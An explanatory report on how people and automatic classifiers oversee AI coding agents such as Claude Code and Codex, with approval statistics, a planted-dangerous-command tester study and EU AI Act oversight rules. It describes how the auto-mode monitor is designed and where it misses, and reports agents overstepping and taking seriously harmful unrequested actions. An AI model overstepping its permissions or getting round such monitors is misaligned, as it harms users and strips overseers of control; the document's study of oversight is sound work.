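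Both companies now let another AI model answer these requests. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit the user's project without a check, but most other actions go to a classifier. A fast filter, set to err towards blocking, first approves or stops each action, and the classifier reasons at length only about those the filter stops. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

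Codex works similarly, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". In the snapshot, the automatic reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests. Codex found another way to continue after four of the seven rejections and asked the user about the other three, so the user made three decisions instead of 720.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same default for most of its other apps.

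### What a 97 percent approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suggests that many users click through by reflex. The rate alone is weak evidence of this, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were safe. For comparison, Codex's automatic reviewer approves about 99 percent of requests.

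By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves certain commands in advance, and these rules were often broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which can run almost any program.

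These users had already given up most of their supervision to avoid interruptions. An automatic check adds protection for someone who had switched the prompts off, but it could replace careful supervision with something worse for someone who read every prompt.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work. Some of these rejections may have nothing to do with safety, since a user can turn down a harmless plan because they prefer a different design, but they show that people still read some of what they are asked to approve.

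### Do experienced users watch more or less?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent among users with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

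Experienced users may be growing complacent because little has gone wrong, in which case an automatic check would reassure them further. Or they may have stopped approving everything, which was nearly useless as supervision, and started watching the agent and stepping in, which works better. Anthropic favours the second explanation because interruptions rose along with automatic approval.

The interruptions are weaker evidence of safety than they look. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Some corrections may have prevented harm, but many probably just saved time. Users who approve each step can reject an action at the approval prompt, which doesn't count as an interruption. If the switch to automatic approval explained the whole rise, and sessions in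 both modes had the same number of turns, users would have to interrupt about 21 percent of turns when approving automatically and 1 percent when approving each step. The real gap is probably smaller, and experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

Other figures in the study are consistent with a decline in supervision. Among businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people appeared to be involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on highly complex ones. Inside Anthropic, people intervened 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. But the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same months, so people may have intervened less because it needed less help.

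The study covers late 2025 and early 2026, before the automatic check became the default, so it shows how people's supervision changed as they got used to the agent, not how the check affected it.

### People and software face the same dangerous commands

To compare the two kinds of approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked with a coding agent in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The table, calculated from the published totals, shows what the testers and auto mode did with the same commands.

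| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89 percent. On these figures, auto mode would let through fewer dangerous commands than human checking does, even if people stopped checking entirely. Keeping the prompts as well would add almost nothing, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

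The testers' catch rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. They were approving actions by hand, so an automatic check can't have made them less careful, and there was little supervision left for one to displace.

But the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose if something went wrong, so they probably read less carefully than someone whose own company's database was at stake. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, while real mistakes can be subtler. In an earlier test, auto mode missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. Employees had refused to approve some of those 52 actions, so people evidently do catch some real mistakes. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for somebody who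 reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Another of Anthropic's safety results is weaker evidence of the check's effect. The company commissioned an evaluation of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks switched off, only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded on average against the company's latest models, so the models resisted nearly all attacks without the check.

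### The rate of harmful actions

The best way to tell complacency from better supervision would be to compare how often agents do serious harm with manual approval and in auto mode. Anthropic has begun to do this, using a model to grade the harm in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

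These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged one in 100 manual sessions and three in 100 auto-mode sessions. Serious harm would then have occurred in about 6.3 per 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 per 10,000 auto-mode sessions, which would reverse the result. Users also chose their own mode, and those who adopted auto mode early may have been more skilled or had safer projects.

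Anthropic could run a much better test by randomly assigning the default mode to new users and grading a random sample of sessions. If serious harm occurred in seven of every 10,000 sessions, grading about 67,000 sessions in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a halving of that rate. A company with millions of sessions could do this easily. The August change of default also allows a rougher comparison, because Enterprise customers kept manual approval for longer.

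The test should also record what users do. If people in auto mode are watching, they should stop some of the harmful actions the check allows, and do so before the damage spreads. Researchers could measure this by planting harmless actions in ordinary sessions.

Some users have stopped watching their agents work. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, runs research agents overnight and reviews their finished work in the morning. This can still be good supervision if the agents can't do anything irreversible overnight and the morning review is careful. Users at businesses that adopted auto mode submit about 25 percent more batches of code for review. If their colleagues spend the same total time reviewing, each batch gets a fifth less time on average.

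### Scientists checking an agent's work

The automatic checks cover actions such as deleting data or leaking secrets, but not mistakes in an analysis. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes how scientists look for such mistakes. Passi and Singh did fieldwork with a computational biology team that tests agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary laboratory tasks.

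In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged the data for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the agent would have passed. The team found the error only by reviewing how the agent had reached the answer. A permission prompt would hardly have helped, because nothing about running the analysis looked dangerous.

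Ryo, the lead researcher, had a quick check for another task, in which the agent had to work out when a fly's leg was on the ground. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so on a plot of their positions, one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something has already gone wrong. But the plot can look normal even when every label is off by one video frame, which can happen because some programming languages count from zero and others from one.

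Reading everything an agent does is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, containing 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The scientists could also guide an agent beforehand with detailed instructions, but they worried that this would amount to giving it the solution, and ordinary users would have to spend time writing the instructions.

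Passi and Singh conclude that people can intervene effectively only if they know enough about a system, can see what it is doing and can control it. They recommend, for example, letting users click on part of an answer to see the steps behind it. Their cases support this well, but don't show how often scientists miss errors. The team's job was to test agents, so its members probably checked for errors much more carefully than a scientist who just wanted a result.

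### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, which Passi also co-wrote, claims that overseeing wears down the overseer. It cites a study of experienced developers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. It also cites developers' own accounts of struggling to stay engaged, and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI model.

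This evidence is suggestive at best. Writing an essay with AI is different from supervising an agent, and developers may take shortcuts to save time without losing any skill. The fall in the testers' catch rate from 17 to 5 percent is more direct evidence that supervising wears people down, but the testers may have recovered by the next morning. The drop is better evidence for shorter sessions and regular breaks than for lasting damage. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial also found no significant loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI.

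The paper suggests that inattention could make future agents harder to supervise. Tired users may approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim. If developers treat those approvals as a sign of quality when they train new models, the models will learn to produce more such plans. This is plausible, but the paper presents it as a risk, not as something researchers have observed.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The paper replies that agents act, whereas search engines only return results for people to judge, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Anthropic's experienced users have adapted by supervising differently, but nobody has shown that they catch more harmful actions.

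The proposed remedies include planted errors, regular work without AI, and having someone other than the person who benefits from an action approve it. The last is difficult for an individual user, because the same person wants the task finished and is supposed to stop it if necessary. Employers would have to pay for the extra checking, which costs more per error caught as agents improve. According to the paper, measuring how carefully people review is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to judge reviewers' performance.

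### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control.

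The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 calls for measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, and doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. Anthropic argues that a rule requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company benefits when its agents face fewer interruptions, but the tester experiment supports its argument as it applies to routine prompts.

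Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the areas covered, so an agent that ranks job applicants would probably qualify, but one that fixes ordinary software probably wouldn't. An amendment published in July 2026 postponed the duties for these uses, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

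*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) explains that technical standards and national enforcement bodies weren't ready in time. The amendment also weakened a general duty to ensure staff understand AI. Organisations now only have to take measures to support that understanding, though Article 26 still calls for trained overseers.

Critics doubt that people can do what the law expects of them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* objects that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it. Passi and Singh warn that users may become "moral crumple zones", Madeleine Elish's term for people who take the blame for failures that others shaped. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that if a system causes harm, it will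 matter how closely the overseer followed the instructions.

The Act offers some protection against this because it places the duties on suppliers and on the organisations that use the systems, not on the individual overseer. An employer who gives someone hundreds of prompts a day and no time to read them has arguably failed to provide the necessary support. But IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that companies often assume an organisational chart is enough to show that they have assigned oversight. A regulator could instead ask for the results of planted tests. If a company's overseers caught only 5 percent of dangerous actions, as the testers did late in their sessions, the company could hardly claim that its oversight was effective or blame the person who approved a dangerous action.
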